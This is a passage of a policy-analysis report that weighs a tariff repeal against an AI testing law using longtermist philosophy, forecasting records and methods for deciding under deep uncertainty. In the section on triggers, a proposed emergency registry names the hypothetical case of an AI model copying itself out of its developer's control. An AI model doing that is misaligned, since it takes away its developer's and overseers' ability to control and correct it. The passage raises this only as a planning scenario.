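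Package B avoids this problem because it costs the government little. At the draft bill's $100 million a year, ten years of testing would cost $1 billion. Leaving aside any delay, the testing is worth that much if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by at least one in 3.4 million.

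## Whether distant effects can be foreseen

An analyst who counts people born in 2200 needs some reason to think that a law passed in 2027 will still affect them, and for the better, whereas one who counts only people alive today need not predict anything beyond their lifetimes. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no rational person would be guided by a forecast reaching more than a few centuries ahead. *How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson, 2023) derives several impossibility results that pose a problem for critics who would reject longtermism even if people had promising ways to help future generations. If those results hold, ethics alone may not settle whether to accept longtermism, and much depends on whether people have such ways.

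### Three separate problems

The effects of a policy can fade. Suppose Congress repeals the July 2026 duties and a later president restores them under another statute. By 2040 the economy might look almost exactly as it would have without the repeal. Similarly, a law requiring tests designed for today's language models would achieve little once companies built AI differently. This fading is often called *washing out*, although some philosophers use that phrase for lasting effects whose unpredictable good and bad parts cancel out.

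Effects can also last without anyone knowing whether they are good or bad, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*. Freer trade with China might make war less likely by giving both countries more to lose, or more likely by helping China pay for a larger navy. Mandatory AI testing might catch a dangerous model, or it might let a country that does no testing take the lead.

*Fanaticism* means letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit decide what to do. A fanatic might repeal a tariff because there is one chance in a trillion that doing so keeps the peace at the moment that determines whether humanity ever settles other planets. She might fund an AI safety project because it has the same chance of preventing extinction. If enough people could live in the future, the expected benefit of either choice outweighs any benefit that an economist can measure.

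Durable institutions can make effects fade more slowly, and research can sometimes reveal whether an effect is good or bad. But people who knew every probability exactly could still disagree about fanaticism, that is, about whether tiny chances of enormous outcomes should dominate a decision.

### How slowly effects must fade

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney calculates how long a benefit must last for a longtermist project to do more good than an ordinary one. He imagines a foundation with $1 million to give away. It could buy vitamin A supplements, which save a life for about $3,000, gaining about 10,000 years of healthy life in total. Or it could fund work that reduces the risk of human extinction, such as research on new pathogens. He ignores any good the second option does in the next 1,000 years, to make the test harder for it.

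He also gives the grant very little chance of working. He assumes that if humanity spent all its labour for 1,000 years on nothing but survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A million dollars would hire ten people for a year, which is about two-trillionths of that labour. He therefore estimates that the grant would raise the chance of survival by two-trillionths of a percentage point, or one in 50 trillion. He considers this estimate almost certainly far too low.

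If the grant does save humanity, the benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or another intelligent species might have evolved and taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit therefore shrinks over time just as it would at a discount rate of r.

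In the simpler version of the model, people never leave the solar system, and civilisation produces the same value v every year until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about 500 million years. If p is the grant's chance of making the difference, its expected value is

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, or roughly p × v ÷ r.

The approximation works as long as a nullifying event is likely within 500 million years. Tarsney sets v at six billion years of healthy life, so p × v is 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year that the benefit lasts. To match the vitamins, the benefit has to last about 83 million years on average, so r must be below 0.000000012. He calls that extremely demanding, since the yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth could by itself exceed that limit.

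In the other version, people start settling the stars in the year 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars settled grows roughly with the cube of time, so the value at stake keeps rising while the chance that the grant still matters falls. The grant is now the better choice if r is below 0.000135, or about one nullifying event every 7,400 years. The assumption about space travel raises the threshold by a factor of more than 10,000.

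| Average time between nullifying events | Value of the grant if people stay in the solar system (vitamins = 1) | Value if people settle other stars (vitamins = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

The middle column looks very bad for longtermism mostly because p is so small. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction, and civilisation in the solar system became 100 times as valuable as it is today, the grant would still be the better option even if a nullifying event occurred about every 170 years.

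The same method applies to package B, the AI testing law. The original break-even of 0.3 points assumed that the loss would last a century unless the law prevented it. Suppose instead that, at an average rate of 1% a year, something happens that would have ended the loss anyway or would have caused it despite the law. The century of losses then counts as 63 years, and the break-even rises to about 0.5 points. At 5% a year it is 1.5 points, and at 10% it is 3 points. These figures are illustrative and undiscounted. A law that cut the chance of the loss by one point would still match the tariff repeal at a rate of just over 3% a year. That rate is far higher than Tarsney's grant could withstand, because a national law could plausibly do much more than ten researchers.

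Tarsney adds that the effects of efforts to reform institutions probably fade faster than those of efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. This applies to both trade reform and a testing law, so any very long-run benefit from the law would have to come from something irreversible that it prevented while in force.

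### Small chances and large numbers

Nobody knows r, and Tarsney shows that this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose someone thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 that people will settle the stars, and if they do, only one chance in 1,000 that nullifying events are as rare as one in a million years. Those two chances alone make the grant worth at least 47 times as much as the vitamins. This is because when people average over possible rates, the lowest rate dominates the distant future. Weitzman gave the same reason for falling discount rates.

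But that advantage depends on a scenario with a probability of one in a million, in which the grant has one chance in 50 trillion of making a difference. If future people captured most of each star's energy and used it to run computers full of happy simulated minds, every star would be worth vastly more. Giving that possibility one chance in a million, on top of the other two, makes the grant worth more than 100 billion times as much as the vitamins. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that the right probability might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make the scenario irrelevant. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, but admits that the evidence doesn't clearly prove the reviewer wrong.

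Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds if people should simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it holds only because of tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. He has also developed a rule for when people may ignore small probabilities, and he finds that choices like his example are borderline under that rule.

This objection applies much less to Package B. If the risk of a catastrophe is 10% and the law cuts it to 9.9%, the law has one chance in 1,000 of preventing the catastrophe, and the catastrophe is not far-fetched. A legislator could ignore every chance below one in a million and still vote for the law. But she should be careful with such a rule, because she would reject 1,000 separate measures that each cut the risk by one in ten million, even though together they would cut it by one in 10,000.

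The law's one chance in 1,000 is a guess. A guess of one in 100,000 would not be obviously wrong, and at that figure the law is worth less than repealing the July duties, unless the catastrophe kills people or lasts much longer than a century.

### When nobody knows the sign

In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness. In *simple cluelessness*, an act has huge unforeseeable effects, but there is no more reason to expect bad ones from doing it than from not doing it. For example, helping a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which changes when they get home and perhaps which children they later have. One of those children's descendants could be a tyrant, but refusing to help is just as likely to produce one. These possibilities cancel, so the choice can rest on the stranger's convenience. The same reasoning can apply when a tariff repeal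 changes which sailors meet in which ports, or when an AI hearing makes a few staff members late getting home.

In *complex cluelessness*, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in each of two opposite directions, and no agreed way to weigh those reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is giving to a charity that prevents malaria. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. The reasons on each side differ in kind, so they don't cancel out.

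Complex cluelessness affects the tariff repeal as well as the AI law, because nobody knows whether the repeal would raise or lower the risk of war. The repeal looks safe mainly because economists leave war out of the estimate. If a great-power war would cost ten years' GDP, a rise of 0.035 percentage points in its chance would cancel the gain from ending the July duties early, which is 0.35% of a year's GDP.

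Andreas Mogensen took the argument further in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), arguing that when evidence is this vague, a reasonable person should have a range of probabilities rather than a single one. A permissive rule that he finds plausible excludes an option only if some alternative is better at every probability in the range. Since nearly everything has large and obscure long-run effects, the rule excludes very few options. A donor who cares about all those effects may be unable to say that preventing malaria is better than granting wishes to seriously ill children.

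Suppose reasonable estimates of the AI law's effect run from a one-point cut in the chance of the century-long loss to a half-point rise. The law is then worth between plus 10% and minus 5% of a year's GDP. If reasonable estimates of the repeal's effect on the chance of war run from a 0.1-point cut to a 0.1-point rise, the repeal is worth between plus 1.35% and minus 0.65%. On Mogensen's permissive rule, either choice is acceptable. Someone who instead used the midpoint of each range as a single probability would value the law at 2.5% and the repeal at 0.35%, and would have to choose the law.

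Cluelessness is therefore a poor reason to drop AI governance and return to trade, but it affects the two packages differently. If both packages' distant effects cancelled out, the repeal would still have a modest gain that economists can estimate, while the AI law would have little benefit to set against its cost beyond fewer near-term incidents. However, some doubts about the AI law concern things that people can observe within a few years, such as whether testing delays releases or drives developers abroad, whereas probably no observation could show what the July duties did to the chance of war.

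Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available now will have a non-negligible positive influence more than a billion years ahead. An advocate of AI governance can accept this, because in Tarsney's space-settlement model, 99% of the grant's value arrives within the first million years or so if nullifying events come every 100,000 years on average. Counting even one century of effects may be enough for the comparison with tariffs.

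### Aiming at a nearer event

Advocates of AI governance have a good reply to doubts about foreseeing distant effects. They only have to predict whether testing makes a catastrophe less likely in the next few decades. Because extinction is permanent, they don't have to trace a chain of consequences from 2027 to 2300. Similarly, a doctor can predict a vaccine's main benefit without knowing what the child will do when she grows up.

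Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, provides a useful test. He doubts that long-run benefits swamp short-run ones in most of the decisions people face, and notes that longtermism was originally meant for philanthropists free to support any cause. Harris, who summarised the paper, lists three obstacles: *rapid diminution*, when effects don't persist; *washing out*, when people can't predict the effects that do persist; and *option unawareness*, when people fail to recognise the best long-run option even though they have it. (Here washing out has its other meaning, so what most people call washing out is Thorstad's rapid diminution.)

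The reply works well against rapid diminution in the case of extinction, since Tarsney thinks a replacement civilisation would appear at most once in a million years. It is weaker for lock-in, because nobody has seen a regime last for thousands of years, and it fails for most ordinary harms from AI. If a faulty model shut down hospitals for a week, the deaths would be permanent, but the effect on society a century later would probably be slight.

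The reply also does much less to address washing out. Moving the target closer removes the need to predict the 23rd century, but people who fear haste and people who fear losing the race disagree about the next decade or two. AI testing also differs from asteroid tracking, which Thorstad accepts as a good case for longtermism. Astronomers can calculate orbits decades ahead, and it is hard to see how looking for asteroids could make a collision more likely. AI testing has no such reliable physics behind it, and it could plausibly backfire in several ways.

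Option unawareness matters most for claims that a policy is the best of all, such as the claim that a particular AI law is the best use of a nation's effort. A far better bill than those before Congress may never occur to anyone. This matters less when a legislator is comparing package A with package B, because the legislator needs to know only which of the two is better.

Another advantage of the nearer target is that people can check predictions about it sooner. The accuracy of past predictions then gives some idea of how much to trust new ones.

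### Political forecasts over 25 years

Old long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy points out that many were too vague to be clearly right or wrong, and that agencies may have stopped measuring the variables being forecast. Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could be used to judge accuracy.

The best evidence on forecasts 25 years ahead comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, because nuclear status and borders change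 slowly and for partly known reasons. They counted anyone who had worked professionally on a subject as an expert on it.

They used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The table compares people with two mechanical forecasts. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the average frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

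| Subject and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Average frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

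Accuracy fell over longer periods but didn't vanish. In 25-year forecasts, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that didn't. Expertise brought no advantage in forecasting border changes, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as in the nuclear forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that bomb engineering follows clearer principles than the politics of secession.

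Much of the result depends on three countries, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers in the period. Forecasters had about a minute per country, and a scale with steps of ten percentage points led them to answer zero 65% of the time. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they asked fairly easy questions about a calm period. They also extrapolated the trend and found that the nuclear experts would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century, while border forecasts would be no better than that constant forecast after just over 50 years. The nuclear result is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no change" gives an error score of 0.12 over 25 years, less than half that of a constant 50%.

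We can learn more about AI from forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. No attack happened, so the experts scored better. Had one happened in that decade, the experts would have scored worse with the same methods (0.85 against 0.73). The two groups' estimates for a 100-year period were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%. Because we observe only one history, we can't tell from a quarter-century without a rare catastrophe whether the true risk was moderate or negligible.

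### Three years of AI forecasts

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Clancy took his estimates of extinction by a pathogen from this tournament. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

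Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

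The forecasters underrated some technologies but overrated carbon removal. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected about half that, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the rule that continued the trend.

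These results weaken the claim that advanced AI is a nearby and predictable target, because skilled people misjudged its progress over three years. They expected that progress to come later than it did, so their error doesn't support the view that there is plenty of time. The Forecasting Research Institute found no support for using short-run accuracy to decide whose long-term risk estimates to trust, because the correlation between overall accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero. The experts' better record on AI progress is therefore not a reason to give more weight to their higher estimates of AI risk.

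### Economic forecasts

Economists don't have a strong forecasting record either. In an earlier project lasting almost 20 years, Philip Tetlock asked experts to rate the likelihood of three possible outcomes. For example, they might estimate the chances that a country's growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, as Collins explains in *21 Expert Political judgment*. Over one to five years, the experts had trouble beating a forecast based only on how often each outcome had happened before. Tetlock and colleagues list macroeconomic indicators among the subjects where this was so.

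Turning points in the economy are the hardest to predict. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found that private forecasters predicted only two of the 60 recessions of the 1990s a year in advance. Growth over a decade is not much easier to predict, though it is steadier in rich countries such as the United States. William Easterly and three co-authors showed in 1993 that the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and its growth in the next was only 0.1 to 0.3, so past growth accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in later growth.

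Economists can estimate what a tariff costs without predicting GDP. If a pandemic makes the economy 5% smaller in 2030, it does so with or without the July duties, and an estimate that the duties reduce GDP by 0.1% may still be about right. Trade policy has an advantage over AI governance here because economists can check such estimates against many past tariff changes, although their figures for the recent tariffs still differ widely.

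### From decades to centuries

The forecasting records show how well people predict what will happen, but choosing between policies depends on predicting what would happen with and without each policy. None of the scored forecasts tests this directly, since only one of the two outcomes can be observed. Someone who forecasts AI progress well might have no idea whether a testing law reduces risk, while a poor forecaster might correctly believe that it does, because they can see that a company is more likely to fix a flaw once somebody has found it.

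Nobody can extend a 25-year forecasting record to 250 years just by continuing the curve. That would work only if the world kept changing in the way it did during the forecasts, and advanced AI is one of the things most likely to end that pattern. A record of predicting slow changes is especially weak evidence about an event with no precedent. Some distant effects are still predictable. Anyone can be confident that if humanity dies out in 2040 there will be no human economy in 2240, although nobody can say how large that economy would otherwise have been.

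Track records are more useful for the early steps of the argument. Forecasters could predict how often outside testers will find a dangerous capability that the developer missed, how often the company will delay a release as a result, and whether rival countries will catch up in the meantime. For tariffs, they could predict whether a repeal will still be in force after five years and how many importers will have changed suppliers. People could score all of these predictions within a few years. The remaining steps, from a prevented disaster or a freer market to the condition of the world in 2200, would still rest on argument, and that argument is much shorter for extinction than for anything else either package might affect.

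## Choosing policies under deep uncertainty

Congress has to decide what to do about tariffs and AI testing even if nobody can forecast the results. The calculations so far used expected value, which requires a probability for every outcome. For AI, those probabilities were mostly guesses. Other methods need fewer probabilities or use them later in the analysis, and can lead to a different choice.

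### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A car insurer mostly faces risk, because its records show roughly how many of its customers will crash next year, though not which ones.

*Ambiguity* means knowing the possible outcomes but not their odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if there were fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if there were more than 30 black balls. No single probability for black fits both choices, so people seem to dislike the ambiguity itself.

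In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the outcomes. They took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by Kenneth Arrow. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) call these three conditions model, parameter and objective uncertainty, and any one of them is enough to make a situation deeply uncertain.

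AI governance involves all three kinds of deep uncertainty. People disagree about whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether it matters if future people never come to exist. Trade policy involves some deep uncertainty too, as the dispute over tariffs and foreign capital shows, but hardly anyone expects the July 2026 duties to affect whether civilisation survives.

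### Decision rules

The table gives invented payoffs, in arbitrary points, for a government that puts most of its effort into economic policy, puts most of it into AI governance, or splits it between the two.

| Strategy | AI proves ordinary | AI is transformative and governance works | AI is transformative and governance backfires | Average | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
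| Economic policy first | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| AI governance first | 4 | 100 | −20 | 28 | −20 | 30 |
| A mix | 8 | 75 | −5 | 26 | −5 | 25 |

Someone who maximises expected value and thinks the three futures equally likely should put AI governance first, because it has the highest average payoff. Someone who follows *maximin*, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, chooses the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. They should put economic policy first, because its payoff never falls below 10.

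*Minimax regret*, which the statistician L. J. Savage proposed around 1950, leads to choosing the mix. A strategy's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that future. If governance works, the mix's payoff is 75 and the best is 100, so its regret is 25. If governance backfires, the mix's payoff is −5 and the best is 10, so its regret is 15. If AI proves ordinary, its regret is 2. The mix's largest regret is 25, compared with 30 for AI governance first and 90 for economic policy first.

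To use expected value, the government must state how likely each future is, and "equally likely" is as strong a claim as any other. If the chance that AI proves ordinary stays at one in three, AI governance first is the best choice when the chance of backfiring is below about 38%, the mix is best between 38% and 53%, and economic policy first is best above 53%. The rule also treats a ten-point gain as fully offsetting a ten-point loss, which suits a government that takes many small gambles better than one that takes a single enormous one.

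Maximin needs no probabilities, but it ignores every outcome except each policy's worst. If AI governance scored 9 points in one future and 1,000 in each of the others, a government using maximin would still choose a near-term economic policy that scored 10 in every future. The rule makes most sense when the worst outcome is ruinous and nobody can rule it out.

Minimax regret counts missing a large gain as being as bad as suffering an equally large loss. The choice can also depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme on AI with payoffs of −40, 130 and −60. It is a poor choice under this rule because its regret is 70 if governance backfires. But it raises the best available payoff when governance works to 130, which increases the mix's largest regret to 55, while the largest regret from putting AI governance first is still 30. Under the rule, the government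 should then switch from the mix to putting AI governance first because of a proposal it rejects. Lempert and colleagues list other faults that Savage recognised. When a group uses the rule, a view has the same importance however many people hold it, members can manipulate the result by lying about their own weights, and a very unlikely disaster can determine the choice.

The results can also change when a single payoff in the table shifts by seven points or less out of a hundred, and nobody could estimate such a payoff that precisely. If "AI governance first" has a payoff of −14 instead of −20 when it backfires, its largest regret falls to 24, and it replaces the mix as the choice under minimax regret. If that payoff is −27, the policy's average payoff falls to 25.7, and the mix becomes the best choice on expected value.

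The most doubtful entry is the 10 points for economic policy when AI is transformative and governance would have worked. If good governance would have prevented a disaster, a government that neglected it would suffer that disaster. If the entry is changed from 10 to −50, the economic-policy-first strategy has the worst minimum of the three, and a government using maximin should choose the mix. So maximin, the most cautious rule, supports tariff reform over AI governance only if neglecting AI governance is safe, which is the main point in dispute.

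### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation RAND, argue that governments should look for a strategy that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, and give up looking for the best strategy in the most likely one. They call such a strategy *robust*. Their method, robust decision making, has five steps:

1. People list the actions they could take, the uncertain factors outside their control, the ways the two might interact, and the measures of success that different groups care about.
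2. A computer simulates a strategy in hundreds or even millions of combinations of those factors and calculates its regret in each.
3. The computer searches for futures in which the strategy does badly.
4. People revise the strategy to deal with those failures, and the computer tests it again.
5. When they run out of time or ideas, they work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before some other strategy became the better bet.

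They demonstrated it on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century, using a simple simulation of a rich North and a poor South. They began with 16 strategies that sped up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output by a fixed amount, from zero to four percentage points in each region. All 16 failed badly in a wide range of futures. Speeding it up by one point did too little when the economy grew faster than technology became cleaner, and a crash effort was excessive when the problem would mostly have gone away without it.

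They then tried targets that governments would adjust their policies to meet. The computer found a future in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and governments stuck to the target while the Southern economy collapsed. So the researchers added a safety valve that relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost passed 1% of GDP. This version had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. In the worst of these, the safety valve let pollution grow until epidemics killed much of the population.

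The researchers used probabilities only at that point, to work out how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be for another strategy to be better. They present the exercise as a demonstration and make no recommendations about pollution, partly because RAND colleagues stood in for the public.

The same steps can improve the options in the invented table. Putting AI governance first does badly when governance backfires, so suppose Congress adds a compulsory review that would let it repeal a harmful law early. The payoff when governance backfires improves from −20 to −8. Companies take a temporary law a little less seriously, so the payoff when governance works falls from 100 to 97. The average payoff rises to 31 and the largest regret falls to 18, both better than for any of the original strategies. If there is still a one-in-three chance that AI proves ordinary, putting economic policy first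 has a higher expected value only if governance is at least four times as likely to backfire as to work. A committee could debate that ratio more usefully than whether the chance of backfiring is 31% or 36%.

Water planners have used the method for real decisions. In 2010, Lempert and David Groves reported on the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves part of the region east of Los Angeles. They found that the plan could become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. Letting the agency update the plan as conditions changed eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes in the simulations. The most promising strategy eliminated more than 80%. Under it, the agency would expand groundwater storage and recycling early, monitor supply and demand, and invest in efficiency and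 storm-water capture if shortages seemed likely.

Hydrologists can check their simulations against long records of rain and river flow, but no comparable simulation exists for AI's effects on society. Language models might help people draft one, since Pei and colleagues got ChatGPT to produce acceptable planning models of a polluted lake and an electricity market after a few rounds of human correction. However, the lake is a standard exercise with a published solution, whereas nobody agrees on the basic structure of a model of AI's effects.

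The closest attempt so far, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), uses argument instead of simulation. This RAND report, drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, separates investments that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, tracking of AI's capabilities and international forums. In the second group, strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI arrives soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if it arrives late.

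Much of package B, the AI testing law, builds evaluation capacity, so the package rates well, as does some near-term economic policy. Governments need years to set up retraining schemes, portable benefits and better unemployment insurance, and Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should start before workers lose their jobs. Package A, the tariff repeal, may also be worth doing in most futures, but it does little to prepare for any of them.

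The report also presents the usual case for preparing early, which is that hiring testers 20 years too soon wastes some money, while hiring them too late may mean missing a disaster. It then raises two objections, that premature rules can discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost, and that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of the proposed investments will not be ready in time if advanced AI arrives within a few years, as some company heads expect. In a robust decision analysis, that would be a reason to revise the strategy by starting with whatever an agency could do in months.

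### Adaptive pathways

In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and three co-authors published dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method for planning a sequence of actions. They developed it for managing water in the Netherlands. Planners list the available actions and estimate the conditions in which each would stop being good enough. They then draw the possible routes from one action to the next, like a metro map, and choose first steps that leave good routes open. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a handbook published in 2019, includes the method among five approaches to designing plans, along with robust decision making and info-gap theory.

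Planners also need to know when to change course. A *signpost* is something they measure, and a *trigger* is the value at which they act. Suppose a dyke is high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, the sea rises one centimetre a year, and building a higher dyke takes 20 years. The trigger then has to be a rise of 30 centimetres, when the existing dyke is still high enough.

Slow preparation is an even bigger problem with AI because the signposts change so quickly. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours, and that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. If Congress needs three years to pass a law and staff an agency, that length will double nine times, growing 512-fold. Congress would therefore have to start when AI could complete tasks of about 19 minutes. On METR's estimates,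 AI passed that point between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the agency already existed and could act within four months, the trigger could be 80-hour tasks. This is an argument for creating the agency well before anyone agrees on what it should forbid.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for abandoning plans that assume AI will arrive late: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Both are hard to observe. METR's tests can't detect the first because they become unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. Other signposts have become outdated within months. The RAND report, published in April, described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By September, FrontierMath's owner, Epoch AI, had declared the hardest tier saturated, according to QbitAI's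 *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Experts disagree about whether a trigger should cause a response automatically. Sarma and colleagues advise against it because people can't specify the right threshold or response far in advance. They note that AI has passed professional exams and other milestones, but no single one has led to a dramatic change in policy. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, found that four major sets of AI rules, from the United States, China and the European Union, could all change over time but didn't specify what information should lead to a change. They don't consider this a defect, since detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency.

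The drawback of that flexibility is that a government under pressure can always decide that the moment hasn't come. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) prefers commitments made in advance. He proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and agencies would file plans for specified emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. Each plan would name the trigger, the response and the resources set aside for it. A company might post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act.

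The idea would fit with the incident reports in package B, because a report is more useful if the people who receive it have already agreed on what to do. But it is only a proposal, and companies might file vague plans to keep their freedom. A law could also use a trigger to force a decision without dictating the outcome. For example, Congress could require a vote within 60 days of a serious incident and still be free to vote for doing nothing.

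### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it can be before a strategy stops being good enough. If ũ is the estimate, u the true value and r the lowest acceptable payoff, the robustness of a strategy is the largest error h such that

payoff(u) ≥ r for every u between ũ − h and ũ + h.

The planner chooses the strategy that can tolerate the largest error. In this example, the uncertain quantity in the payoff table is b, the probability that AI governance backfires. The estimate of b is one in three, and the chance that AI proves ordinary is held at one in three. The expected payoff is 68 − 120b for AI governance first, about 52.7 − 80b for the mix, and 10 for economic policy first, whatever the value of b. The next table shows how many percentage points b can rise above the estimate before each strategy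 falls short.

| Lowest acceptable expected payoff | Economic policy first | A mix | AI governance first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Any error | 20 points | 15 points |
| 20 | Always falls short | 7.5 points | 6.7 points |
| 25 | Always falls short | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

A government that will settle for a payoff of 10 should put economic policy first, one that needs 20 should choose the mix, and one that needs 25 should put AI governance first. The method shows that a government that insists on a higher payoff has to rely more heavily on its estimate. Ben-Haim also devised a measure for people who care more about windfalls than safety. Lempert and colleagues think it might suit an entrepreneur willing to risk a lot for great wealth.

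The main criticism, from the University of Melbourne mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, is that an info-gap analysis works outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. If the true chance of backfiring is 60%, the expected payoff is −4 for AI governance first and about 5 for the mix, and the small differences in tolerance around one in three are irrelevant. He also argues that the method is a version of maximin applied only near the estimate. Info-gap theory is therefore a reasonable way to test a figure that people have some grounds for, such as the yearly cost of a tariff, but a poor way to decide about AI when the best estimate is a guess.

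### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile when a decision is hard to undo and people will know more later. Economists have called the benefit of waiting *option value* or *quasi-option value* since the 1970s, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it for projects that destroy natural environments.

Suppose a company could release a powerful AI system to everyone today. There is an 80% chance that the system is safe and worth 100 points, and a 20% chance that it does 200 points of permanent damage. Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 40 points on average. Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the system is safe, but the delay would reduce its benefits by 10 points. The company could then release it only if it was safe, for an average of 0.8 × 90, or 72 points. The chance to learn before acting is therefore worth 32 points. If the company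 could instead withdraw a dangerous system quickly and limit the damage to 20 points, releasing it at once would be worth 76 points on average, and testing first would not be worth the delay.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, apply similar reasoning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology speeds up growth in many sectors but might allow disastrous misuse, and some sectors that adopt it can't easily abandon it. People learn about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually and usually to speed up later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that could bring faster growth should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster would destroy more. Companies adopt the technology too quickly if they don't bear all the damage. A rule that treats every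 sector alike helps, but generally isn't enough to correct this.

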